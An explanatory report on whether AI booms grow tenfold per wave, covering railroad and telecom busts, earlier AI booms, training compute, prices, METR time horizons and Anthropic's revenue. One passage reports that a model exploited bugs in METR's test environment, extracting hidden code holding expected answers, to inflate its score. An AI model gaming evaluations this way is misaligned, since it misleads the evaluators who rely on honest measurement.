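### Why estimates of AI's current share differ

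Published figures for AI's share of GDP range from a fraction of one percent to more than two percent, and much of the gap comes from differing definitions. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that they divide worldwide capex by American GDP, which overstates the American share. Their total also includes Amazon's warehouses and other buildings that have little to do with AI, but it leaves out xAI and four smaller cloud companies, which together spent about $38 billion in 2025.

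*AI Investment Will Hit 2% Of U.S. GDP This Year, Analyst Says* (Roeloffs 2026) reports an estimate by the research firm TS Lombard that the United States accounts for more than 80 percent of about $800 billion in worldwide AI investment in 2026. The American share equals about 2 percent of American GDP. Dividing the full $800 billion by American GDP would give 2.5 percent, because it would include foreign spending.

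The research group Epoch AI works from national statistics instead of company accounts. It takes the share of GDP that businesses spent on computers from 2015 to 2022, extends that trend to the present, and attributes any spending above the trend to AI. It then adds official figures for data-centre construction and its own estimate for networking equipment. For networking, it divides the data-centre sales of Arista, a maker of network switches, by Arista's market share, which gives a world market of about $36 billion a year in late 2025. It assigns 70 percent of that to the United States and adds some Nvidia equipment. The method avoids counting warehouses, but if businesses are postponing purchases of ordinary computers to pay for AI, the trend line is too high and the estimate too low.

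The Overshoot's *The Macro Impact of AI on GDP* makes a similar calculation and gets a much smaller number. It finds that GDP in the second quarter of 2025 was only 0.2–0.3 percent larger than it would have been if spending on data centres, computers and communications equipment had followed its earlier trend. The Overshoot suspects that official statistics miss part of what the five big companies invest. The calculation also counts only spending above trend, so it leaves out everything that companies would have bought without the boom.

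Van Nieuwerburgh's railroad figure covers total investment, so it should be compared with total AI investment inside the United States. By TS Lombard's estimate, AI investment in 2026 is slightly below the railroads' twenty-year average of 2.24 percent. It may well pass that average in 2027.

### The railroad bust

American railroad companies borrowed heavily to build new lines. By 1873 they were offering more bonds than investors wanted, partly because a financial crisis in Europe had led investors there to sell. Many railroads went bankrupt and brought down one of the largest banks in New York, and a general panic followed (EconoFact, *Tracking the AI Boom*, 2025). Further panics came in 1893 and 1896.

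The trains kept running under new owners. Prospect's *AI's railroad to corruption* describes how the journey from the east coast to California fell from three months by wagon to less than four days, and how western farmers began to supply eastern cities. Construction also recovered. Van Nieuwerburgh averages railroad investment over 1870–1890, a period that includes the panic of 1873, and the railroad boom is still the largest of the completed booms. A crash in AI shares or lending would therefore not prove that the AI wave was small. Canals fared worse, since railroads made many of them redundant within decades.

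### The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days

The telecommunications boom rested partly on a false claim about how fast internet traffic was growing. In the late 1990s executives, officials and journalists repeated that traffic was doubling every 100 days, or every three or four months. Doubling every 100 days means growing about 12.5 times a year, so this was an early claim of tenfold growth. Companies laid cable across continents and oceans to meet the demand they expected.

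Andrew Odlyzko, a mathematician then at AT&T Labs, spent years checking the claim and tracing its origin. His *off-topic* (2010), a message to a mailing list for network engineers, quotes a US Commerce Department paper of April 1998 that attributes the figure to UUNET, a large internet carrier that belonged to WorldCom. The department cited two sources for the figure, neither of which was a measurement of traffic. One was a white paper by the software company Inktomi, which credited UUNET's Mike O'Dell. The other, cited for a separate sentence with the same figure, was a telephone interview with someone at the market-research firm JD Power, as TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) notes.

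Simple arithmetic showed that the claim could not hold for long. Traffic that doubles every three months grows 16-fold in a year and almost 17 million-fold in six years. American internet backbones, the main long-distance links, carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. Odlyzko calculated in *Internet growth* that by the end of 2000 such growth would have required each of 500 million users to receive 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most of them had modems that received at most 28,000 bits per second, and typically used them for less than an hour a day. Traffic had roughly doubled each year since 1997, still far faster growth than in any other communications service.

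The claim lasted because it had once been true, for a short time in 1995 and 1996, when traffic did grow at about that rate. Then equipment makers and local telephone companies could not keep up, traffic growth slowed, and in 1997 and 1998 the carriers expanded their networks to catch up. This expansion made the old figure look plausible. By 2000 O'Dell was saying that the *capacity* of UUNET's network doubled every four months, and at the end of that year he wrote that traffic was doubling annually while capacity grew eightfold. Listeners who mistook capacity for traffic took a sign of overbuilding as proof of demand. The same mistake is possible with AI capex, which measures how much companies are building, not how much their customers will use.

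When Odlyzko asked experienced engineers in 2010, he learned that many had known by the late 1990s that the claimed rate of traffic growth was wrong. Some had kept quiet out of loyalty to colleagues, and others had found the figure useful in arguments over budgets. Genuity, a smaller carrier, feared that if it published its own lower growth rate, customers would think it was losing market share. At the end of 2000, staff at AT&T's internet service were telling customers that internet traffic grew tenfold a year. When Odlyzko showed the staff that it only doubled, many seemed disappointed, although AT&T's own traffic was growing fourfold and the lower figure meant the company was gaining on its rivals.

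### The telecommunications bust and the unused fibre

From the end of 1997 to the end of 2001, carriers increased the length of long-distance fibre in the United States about fivefold, and better equipment increased each fibre's capacity about a hundredfold. Potential capacity rose about 500-fold, while demand rose about fourfold. According to *Growth of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko, 2001), the crash came when investors realised that capacity far exceeded traffic. Telecommunications companies had run up about $1 trillion in debt, and 23 of them went bankrupt. WorldCom's bankruptcy in 2002 was the largest in American history at the time.

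Global Crossing, which laid undersea cables, forecast traffic correctly but was still hurt by rivals that believed a false forecast. Odlyzko found that it planned for traffic to double each year while the rest of the industry talked of growth of 1,000 percent. It expected competitors to struggle to get cable, ships and permits, but they got them, and Global Crossing went bankrupt too. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements, describes a related danger for AI. In its model, firms compete for a few dominant positions, and each builds more than it would if it considered the effect on the others. Under the paper's cautious assumptions, they invest about 50 percent more than is efficient, even without any false belief about demand.

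Odlyzko estimated that companies wasted $150 billion on unnecessary networks in the United States and another $50 billion elsewhere. The American figure is about a sixth of the $860 billion that Van Nieuwerburgh's share implies for the whole boom. The two estimates may not cover the same assets, but they suggest that most of the spending bought something useful, even though many investors lost their money.

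The surplus fibre also kept its value as a physical asset. In *Internet growth myths*, Odlyzko expected traffic to take a long time to fill it. If capacity had grown 125 times more than demand, demand that doubled every year would catch up in seven years. *Internet Traffic Growth* reports that traffic kept growing at close to that rate for a time. In the 2000s, companies such as Google and Facebook built profitable businesses on a network that others had paid for.

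AI data centres would not survive a seven-year wait nearly as well. About two-thirds of the cost of an AI campus is computing equipment, and Google assumes its servers and networking equipment generally last six years. The buildings and power connections would still be useful after seven years, but owners would have to replace most of the chips.

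## Earlier booms in artificial intelligence

AI had several booms before ChatGPT, and they offer another test of the tenfold claim. Government agencies paid for the first, in the 1960s and early 1970s. In the second, in the 1980s, companies joined them in paying for expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist by applying hundreds of if-then rules. Deep learning, which trains large networks of simulated neurons on data, set off a third boom in the 2010s, and generative AI set off a fourth in 2022. No single statistic covers all four. The earliest figures are research budgets, the 1980s figures are mostly estimates of sales, and the recent figures are investment totals.

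### Government research in the 1960s and 1970s

The field began with a $7,500 grant from the Rockefeller Foundation for a summer workshop at Dartmouth in 1956. According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), AI research became large only after 1962, when the Pentagon's research agency ARPA (later DARPA) opened an office for computing. ARPA funded much of its AI work through broader programmes, so a total is hard to find. Project MAC at MIT spent about a third of its $2.3 million yearly budget on AI, roughly $8 million in 2025 dollars. From 1971 ARPA also spent $3 million a year, about $24 million in 2025 dollars, on systems to understand speech.

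If ARPA's other main AI laboratories, at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the Stanford Research Institute, each received as much as MIT, the total was around $55 million a year in 2025 dollars. This is a guess that could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three.

Many histories say that this boom ended in an "AI winter", a period of falling funding and interest, from about 1974 to 1980. In 1969 Congress restricted the Pentagon to research with a direct military use. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a harsh review of the field for Britain's science research council. DARPA moved money out of robotics and ended the speech programme after five years, amid a dispute over whether the best system had met the programme's targets. According to *AI winter*, AI research in Britain continued at only a few universities until 1983, when the government's £350 million Alvey programme began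 to fund it again.

The historian Thomas Haigh disputes this account in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM. He found that the main American association for AI researchers grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, supposedly the worst years. Membership measures interest rather than money, but the National Research Council also reports that DARPA's payments to MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon did not fall much. The first winter was probably severe in Britain and unpleasant at a few elite American laboratories, which had to justify their work for the first time, but it was not a general collapse.

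### Expert systems in the 1980s

Fear of Japanese competition brought in far more public money. In the early 1980s the Japanese government began its Fifth Generation project to build intelligent computers, and spent roughly $450 million on it over ten years. DARPA responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing programme and committed $1 billion over a planned ten years, though part of that was for chips and supercomputers. Including this programme, US federal funding for AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. The 1988 figure is about $745 million in 2025 dollars, some 14 times the guess for the early 1970s. That guess is mostly assumption, so the apparent tenfold step is uncertain.

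Estimates of the commercial market differ by more than a factor of ten. INPUT's *Information Services Markets Artificial Intelligence 1985-1990* (1985), a market-research report, put sales of AI software and services at $65 million in 1984 and $115 million in 1985. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, says estimates of investment in expert systems are typically around $1 billion for 1985 alone. *AI becomes an industry (1980–present)* (2020) repeats the most familiar version, that the industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

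The estimates cover different things. INPUT counted what customers paid for software and services. It left out the staff that companies such as General Motors and IBM assigned to their own projects, as well as most of the hardware. Many expert systems ran on Lisp machines, expensive workstations built for the programming language that most AI researchers used. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999) puts that market at $200 million in 1986. INPUT forecast another $200 million for software and services that year, and federal research came to $252 million. The sum is about $650 million, with some double counting because the Pentagon was also a customer. In-house projects could plausibly bring it to $1 billion. Reaching "billions" requires a broader definition, and the familiar version of the claim does include robots and vision systems.

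### How the expert-systems boom ended

The best-known expert system, XCON, checked customers' orders for the computer maker DEC and turned them into parts lists. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year. But their rules needed constant revision, and by 1989 DEC employed 59 technical staff to maintain its expert systems, according to Haigh's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM. Companies bought expert systems to replace scarce experts, but they needed other specialists, who were also scarce, to run the software, and few could afford to hire them.

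The systems were also brittle, giving unreliable answers to any question slightly outside their rules. Many never got beyond a prototype.

Meanwhile general-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun became good enough to replace Lisp machines at a much lower price. Lisp Machines Inc., one of the two companies that MIT researchers had founded to sell the machines, filed for bankruptcy in April 1987. Software prices fell too. Phillips describes a factory-planning program that the startup Palladian sold for $136,000 a copy in 1987. Later that year Palladian sold the entire product to a competitor for $30,000, and by 1990 the competitor was selling a version for personal computers at $4,000. Palladian, which had raised more than $20 million, closed in 1989.

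DARPA stopped trying to build a self-driving military vehicle at the end of 1987 and moved money from AI to high-performance computing. The DARPA budget that included basic AI research fell from $35 million in 1991 to $22 million in 1996. Senator dates this AI winter from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s. Haigh describes a two-decade slump and notes that by 2010, English-language books mentioned artificial intelligence less than a third as often as at the peak.

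The technology itself remained in use. According to the National Research Council, the number of American patents related to AI rose from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, partly because the patent office changed its rules. Companies built AI methods into databases, factory controls and office software, and often stopped calling them AI.

That makes the market of the 1990s almost impossible to measure. The US Commerce Department valued it at $900 million in 1993, while BCC, a market-research firm, valued the world market at $11.9 billion in 2002, according to *Artificial Intelligence*. These figures suggest thirteenfold growth in nine years, during what Haigh considers a slump. But KMWorld's *Artificial intelligence past and future* notes that BCC's total included decision support systems, a broad category of business software. Much of the apparent growth may come from the change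 in definition.

### Deep learning and generative AI

Better data exist for the two most recent booms. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* tracks worldwide corporate investment in AI, which rose from $14.6 billion in 2013 to $361 billion in 2021. Investment then fell 44 percent, to $201 billion in 2023, although ChatGPT had appeared in late 2022. By 2025 it had reached $582 billion.

These totals are not directly comparable with the figures for the 1980s. They include takeovers, which made up $214 billion of the 2025 total, and a takeover pays the seller's shareholders without necessarily funding new work. They also leave out most of what the large cloud companies spend on their own data centres.

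The table lists government and corporate money separately because a ratio between the two would mean little. The last two columns adjust for consumer-price inflation.

| Measure | Period | Yearly amount at the time | In 2025 dollars | Ratio to previous period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government AI funding | Around 1970 | $6 million (a guess) | $55 million | |
| | 1988 | $274 million | $745 million | 14 |
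| | 2013–2024 average | $1.7 billion | $2 billion | 2.7 |
| Corporate AI investment | 1985 | $1 billion (rough estimate) | $3 billion | |
| | 2021 | $361 billion | $429 billion | 143 |
| | 2025 | $582 billion | $582 billion | 1.4 |

The 2013–2024 average comes from Stanford HAI's count of $20.4 billion in American contracts and grants over twelve years. That total may include purchases as well as research.

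Corporate investment rose about 194-fold from 1985 to 2025. Growth in the first of the two steps was far above even the loose range of 3.2 to 32, and growth in the second was far below it. A proponent could cite the average factor of 14 per step as support for the tenfold rule, though neither step was close to that average.

The rule also fails with other starting figures. With INPUT's $115 million for 1985, the first ratio would be about 1,250. If "billions" in 1988 meant $2 billion, it would be about 80. The 2021 boom coincided with a general surge in technology investment. If the deep-learning boom is instead taken to end in 2019, at $103 billion, the ratios are about 43 and 4.5. The second is within the loose range, but the first is still too high.

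The generative AI boom is also unfinished, so its ratio may rise. Investment would have to exceed $4 trillion a year in 2025 dollars to reach ten times the 2021 peak.

### Hanson's cycles and the reply from revenue

The economist Robin Hanson was an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993 and says he believed the hype at the time. In the Overcoming Bias post *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, he argues that since 1900 the stock market and enthusiasm for automation have gone through four roughly matching cycles of boom and bust. The stock booms ended around 1929, 1973 and 2000, and he expects the current one to end soon. "GPT" here stands for general-purpose technology, one that is useful across the whole economy, such as steam power, electricity or the personal computer. The benefits of such technologies take decades to arrive because firms must first reorganise their work and invest in whatever else the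 technology needs.

The cycles fit AI's history only loosely. The expert-systems industry collapsed in the late 1980s, more than a decade before the stock boom ended in 2000. Hanson says that in 1984 he joined the "second to last boom", so he apparently treats expert systems and the internet as parts of one cycle. Three completed cycles, 44 and 27 years apart, are little help in dating the next bust. His point about slow payoffs has better support, but it is not evidence against a very large AI wave, since a technology can take thirty years to spread and still be ten times as important as the one before.

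Hanson made a related argument in 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He said that people in every boom pointed mainly to impressive demonstrations, and that the boom of the 2010s looked no different from the outside. At the time, he thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away.

The strongest reply today is that customers are paying for AI on an unprecedented scale. Adjusted for inflation, Anthropic's run-rate revenue of more than $47 billion in May 2026 was about 40 times the combined 1986 estimates for AI software, services and Lisp machines. A business paying for a service every month is much better evidence of usefulness than a demonstration. In *Early days of AI (and AI Hype Cycle)*, the investor Gil goes further and argues that the older record is a poor guide. Gil compares treating generative AI as more of the same to calling an aeroplane a car with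 wings. In the previous wave, by Gil's account, nearly all machine-learning startups failed, and established companies captured most of the value.

Hanson grants that millions of people pay for chatbots. His claim concerns effects large enough to show up in economic growth or in the share of people who work, and a company can earn a great deal before either changes. Still, the revenue weakens the comparison with the 1980s, when many customers never got past a prototype. But the Computer History Museum's *Is Today's AI Boom Different?* (2025) describes an event where Jerry Kaplan, who co-founded the expert-systems company Teknowledge, said "It's different just like last time" and predicted another bust.

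The source of the money has also changed. In 1986 federal research funding was larger than INPUT's forecast for all sales of AI software and services, so a change of policy at DARPA could seriously damage the whole field. In 2025 private investors put $286 billion into American AI companies, 14 times what the federal government had spent on AI contracts and grants in the previous twelve years. A cut in government research funding would hardly slow these companies, but they are far more exposed to a change of mood among investors.

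## Measured growth in AI computing power, price and capability

The growth claim, that the leading company or model grows tenfold every year or two, can be tested against better data than the claims about devices and money. Researchers can estimate how much computing goes into a model, what it costs to use, and how hard a task it can complete. Several of these quantities change tenfold within one to two years.

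### How analysts estimate training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that a developer uses to train a model. Developers rarely publish it for their newest models, so analysts estimate it. If they know the hardware, they multiply the number of chips by each chip's top speed, the length of the run and the utilisation, which is the fraction of top speed that the chips reach. For example, 100,000 chips, each with a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, perform about 3.5 × 10^26 operations if they run for 100 days at 40 percent utilisation.

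Analysts can also estimate training computation from a model's size and the amount of data it was trained on. Training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word fragment) in the training data, so they multiply the number of parameters by the number of tokens, and then by six. OpenAI's GPT-3 of 2020 had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so its training took roughly 3 × 10^23 operations.

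Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold. A tenfold increase takes about 17 months at the fivefold rate, and 15 to 20 months across the interval. The largest training run Epoch AI has an estimate for, xAI's Grok 4 of 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, some 1,600 times as many as GPT-3. Growth between those two models was about 4.2-fold a year, near the bottom of the interval.

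Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train notable AI models of every kind has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. A 2024 Epoch AI report found growth of four to five times a year for notable models, frontier models, language models and the leading companies' top models alike. All of these rates are well below the more than tenfold a year that OpenAI measured in 2018.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

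Epoch AI has broken the growth in training compute since 2018 into its components. The number of chips in a frontier training run rose 1.69-fold a year, the length of the run 1.53-fold, and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. Because growth rates multiply, their shares are best compared using logarithms. On that basis, more chips account for about 40 percent of the growth, longer runs for a third, and faster chips for the rest. Together the three give 3.6-fold annual growth, slightly below the 4.2-fold that Epoch AI measured directly for the same group of models, mainly because some data are missing for some models. Utilisation may have added another 1.1-fold a year, but estimates of it exist for only 22 models.

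Longer training runs can add to the growth in computing power for only a few more years. Epoch AI estimates that a developer who trains for more than about nine months loses to one who starts later with better chips and methods. It finds that training runs for frontier language models have lengthened about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and expects them to reach nine months around 2027, with an interval of 2025 to 2029. If runs then stopped lengthening and nothing else changed, growth in computing power would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year, and a tenfold step would take 22 months. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster.

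According to Epoch AI's dashboard, the cost of training is rising 3.5-fold a year and training compute fivefold. At those rates, each tenfold step in training compute costs about six times as much as the one before. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, had earlier counted chips, energy and staff and found slower cost growth of 2.4-fold a year since 2016. On either estimate, a large part of the growth in training compute comes from higher spending.

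### Training runs are growing faster than the supply of chips

The world's supply of AI computing power grows more slowly than the largest training runs. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023, when ChatGPT's success led to a rush for Nvidia's H100 chip. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mention some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the slowdown is not statistically significant and may just be a lull between generations of chips.

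| Quantity | Growth per year | Time for a tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models (since 2020) | 5× | 17 months |
| Capacity to run AI agents (latest year) | 4.6× | 18 months |
| Cost of training a frontier model | 3.5× | 22 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter (since 2024) | 2.5× | 30 months |
| Number of chips in a training run (since 2018) | 1.69× | 4.4 years |
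| Length of a training run (since 2018) | 1.53× | 5.4 years |
| Chip performance per dollar (since 2023) | 1.49× | 5.8 years |
| Speed of each chip (since 2018) | 1.41× | 6.7 years |

A training run draws on the whole stock of chips in service, not just the latest year's sales. But when sales grow 2.5-fold every year, the latest year's chips make up about 60 percent of all chips ever sold, so the stock soon grows at nearly the same rate as sales.

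Training compute therefore cannot grow fivefold a year indefinitely. Suppose the largest training run uses 1 percent of the world's AI computing power, which grows 2.5-fold a year, including gains from faster chips. If the largest run's compute grows fivefold a year and runs stay the same length, its share doubles every year and passes 100 percent in under seven years. Lengthening runs 1.4-fold a year would extend this to about 13 years, but runs are already close to the nine-month limit. In practice a developer would have to stop earlier, since it also needs chips to serve its customers.

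This limit is probably still some way off. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom alone shipped Google TPUs equivalent to two million H100s in its third fiscal quarter of 2026. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so at 40 percent utilisation those TPUs could do the arithmetic to train twelve models the size of Grok 4 in 90 days. Shortages of power or chips could slow the trend sooner.

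Capacity for inference, which means running a trained model for its users, has grown faster than raw computing power. To produce each token, a chip must fetch the model's parameters and the record of the task so far from memory, so a chip with faster memory can serve more users even if it does arithmetic no faster. Epoch AI built an index that accounts for memory and the links between chips. On this index, the world's capacity to run AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. These figures cover only one year, so they are much weaker evidence of a trend than the figures for training.

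### The price of a fixed level of performance

Prices have fallen even faster than computing power has grown. David Roodman and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimate that the cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter over the past three years, as Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief*. At that rate, the cost falls about 13-fold a year, or tenfold every 11 months. None of the other technologies they compared, including DNA sequencing and lithium batteries, became cheaper as fast.

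They choose a test and a passing score, then track what it costs a model that passes to answer one question. To compare AI with other technologies, they used GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, with a passing score of 81.25 percent. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* reports that a score of 75 percent on the same test cost $0.30 a question in early 2025 and $0.0004 about a year and a half later. That is a 750-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year, so the 13-fold figure is an average of very uneven rates.

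Cost per question is a better measure than list price. AI companies charge by the token, so a model with half the price per token costs twice as much to use if it writes four times as many tokens. An earlier study by Epoch AI used token prices and found that they fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance.

The 13-fold rate may not last. Tom's Hardware reports that, across five tests, the cost of a given level of performance fell by 66 percent a quarter at first but by only 32 percent a quarter two years later. Those rates correspond to falls of about 75-fold and slightly under fivefold a year. The measured fall also probably overstates the real one, because developers can train models to do well on well-known tests. Costs fell less on tests with randomised questions, which are harder to prepare for.

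Cheaper hardware explains little of the fall in price, since chip performance per dollar improves only 1.49-fold a year. Most of the fall must come from better models and software, or from companies accepting lower profit margins.

Falling prices let use grow tenfold while spending stays flat or declines. Suppose an insurance company has a model read 1,000 claims a month at $1 each, for a monthly bill of $1,000. A year later the price has fallen 13-fold, to about 7.7 cents per claim, and the company has the model read 10,000 claims a month. Its use has grown tenfold, but its monthly bill has dropped to about $770. It would have to process 130,000 claims a month to spend ten times as much as in the first year.

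A customer who always moves to harder work gets less of this benefit. Epoch AI points out that tasks AI has only just become able to do often need many more steps, and the developer has to pay for the computing each time. Total spending has grown quickly despite falling prices. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute rises fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

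### What "ten times more capable" could mean

Computing power and prices have units, but capability has no obvious one. A test score of 50 percent cannot rise tenfold. If errors are counted instead, going from 90 to 99 percent correct is a tenfold improvement, but the next tenfold improvement adds less than one percentage point to the score. A model trained with ten times the compute is not necessarily ten times better at anything.

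The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines the results of many tests into one score. Epoch AI estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each test together, so a model gets more credit for doing well on a hard test. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November 2026, scored 174, a record at the time and 1.16 times GPT-5's score. If Epoch AI had put the two reference models at 30 and 50 instead, Fable 5.2 would have scored 74, or 1.48 times GPT-5's score. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so the index cannot show whether one model is ten times as capable as another.

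Gains on such an index can be expressed as multiples, but this doesn't help much. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) describes a similar index that the organization built for mathematics, in which each extra point of ability multiplies a model's odds of answering a given question correctly by a fixed factor. That factor differs between questions, so the same gain in points could multiply the odds by ten on one question and by two on another.

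METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures capability as a length of time, so one model's result can be a multiple of another's. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert takes to complete tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR pays skilled professionals to complete software tasks and records their times. It then gives each model six attempts at each task, fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50 percent. GPT-5's time horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes.

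The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long a model can work unattended. When a model can do a task, it usually finishes several times faster than a person would. A set of a thousand one-hour problems counts as a one-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel.

### Time horizons have grown about tenfold a year

METR (2026) reported in January that the time horizon has doubled every 196 days since 2019, and every 131 days since 2023. A tenfold step takes about 21 months at the first rate and 14 months at the second. The result depends on the tasks. With METR's older set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, so a tenfold step would take 18 months.

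To find the task length at which a model succeeds 50 percent of the time, METR needs some tasks that the model fails, and by spring 2026 the best models failed few of them. Understanding AI noted that the 95 percent interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. In May, Claude Mythos Preview reached about 16 hours, according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*, and METR considers measurements above that level unreliable with the tasks it had then.

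Cheating made the horizon even harder to measure. METR (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol often exploited bugs in the test environment, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted these attempts as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. The choice of scoring method therefore changed the result by a factor of 24, which is more than a year's growth on the trend. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

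In November METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with much longer tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete doubles every 3.6 months. That is almost exactly tenfold growth a year, so the growth claim is true on this measure. As a rough check, the increase from GPT-5's 2 hours and 17 minutes to a 40-hour week is 17-fold and took at most 14 months.

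However, it applies to software tasks that a computer can grade. In the November update, METR also tested models on tasks that need judgement. It asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Similarly, Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work, and none of the models met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest scorers on the ECI.

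*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, goes further and argues that METR's trend greatly overstates progress in real work. It draws on data about how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At OpenAI, the length of task that models completed with 80 percent success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's trend predicts. The OpenAI data cover only four months and may partly reflect which tasks employees chose to hand over. But Naam raises a serious objection to treating tenfold growth in time horizon as tenfold growth in economic value. A model that can do a 40-hour task half the time is not necessarily worth ten times as much as one that can do a 4-hour task half the time, especially if someone has to check the result.

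### Separate waves or steady growth with jumps

If AI capability advanced in stacked S-curves, progress should slow as each method reaches its limits and speed up again when a new one arrives. The best candidate for such a new method is reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI released the first of them, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024.

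In April 2026 Epoch AI tested whether progress had sped up. It took four measures of capability and fitted eight kinds of curve to each, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date. It fitted the curves to earlier data and checked how well they predicted the next six months. For the ECI, METR's time horizon (on a logarithmic scale) and the mathematics index, the best fit was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models started with a jump in capability and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

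A single straight line fitted best on the fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to write working code and no outside tools. The three measures that sped up depend heavily on programming and mathematics, so they are not fully independent. Several smoothly accelerating curves fitted nearly as well as the pair of lines, so the data cannot rule out a gradual speed-up. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the change on the ECI to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model.

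More recent figures from Epoch AI show the best ECI score rising by 14 points a year for reasoning models, compared with 6 for non-reasoning models. On this index, non-reasoning models were still improving when reasoning models arrived. GPT-4.5, the last non-reasoning model in the analysis, scored 137.6 in February 2025, about two points above the trend line for such models. The simplest version of stacked S-curves predicts that the older method would have levelled off first, but the scores look more like steady growth that sped up.

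The pace may have changed again since. Epoch AI's trend for reasoning models, fitted to releases up to June 2026, predicted a best score of about 168 for mid-November, with a 90 percent interval of 164 to 174. Fable 5.2 was at the top of that interval, about five months ahead of the trend line, but a single result like this could be due to chance.

METR found stronger signs of a speed-up inside Anthropic, where it examined internal data from August to October. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The speed-up was 1.9-fold, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, when measured by Anthropic's own index of test results. METR attributed about 80 percent of it to the use of AI in research, though it considered that share very uncertain. Outsiders cannot check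 most of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful. METR also warned that growth in the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

The shape of this speed-up depends on which models are included. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone fit a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no change in the rate of progress afterwards. A single jump no longer fits when Anthropic's unreleased models are included, and progress seems to have become faster in general.

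None of these changes is close to tenfold. The rate of progress on the ECI rose about 2.3-fold with reasoning models, and the rate at Anthropic has roughly doubled since. The ECI trends start in 2023 and METR's in 2019, so neither series is long enough to compare AI with an earlier wave of computing.

Training compute has the longest record, which covers two AI booms, deep learning in the 2010s and generative AI since 2022. Training compute grew at about the same rate in both. At fivefold growth a year, it increases about ten-million-fold in a decade, so a ten-year wave would contain seven tenfold increases rather than one.

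## Growth in AI revenue and use

Revenue measures what customers will pay for AI, while computing power and test scores measure what developers put into it and what their models can do. At one company, revenue has also grown about tenfold a year.

### Tenfold growth at Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel early in 2026 that the company's revenue had grown from zero to $100 million in 2023, to $1 billion in 2024 and to $9–10 billion in 2025. These figures are run rates, not yearly totals. Amodei said this growth could not continue forever and guessed that it would slow somewhat in 2026.

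Growth steepened instead. The company announced a run rate of $14 billion in February, $30 billion in April and $47 billion in May, according to announcements collected by the programmer Simon Willison (2026). By the end of July it was above $65 billion, according to a Reuters report summarised by Inc. Russia. The run rate had risen sevenfold in seven months.

Much of the growth came from Claude Code, an agent that writes and edits software. Anthropic (2026) announced in February that Claude Code's annualized revenue had passed $2.5 billion, more than double its level at the start of the year.

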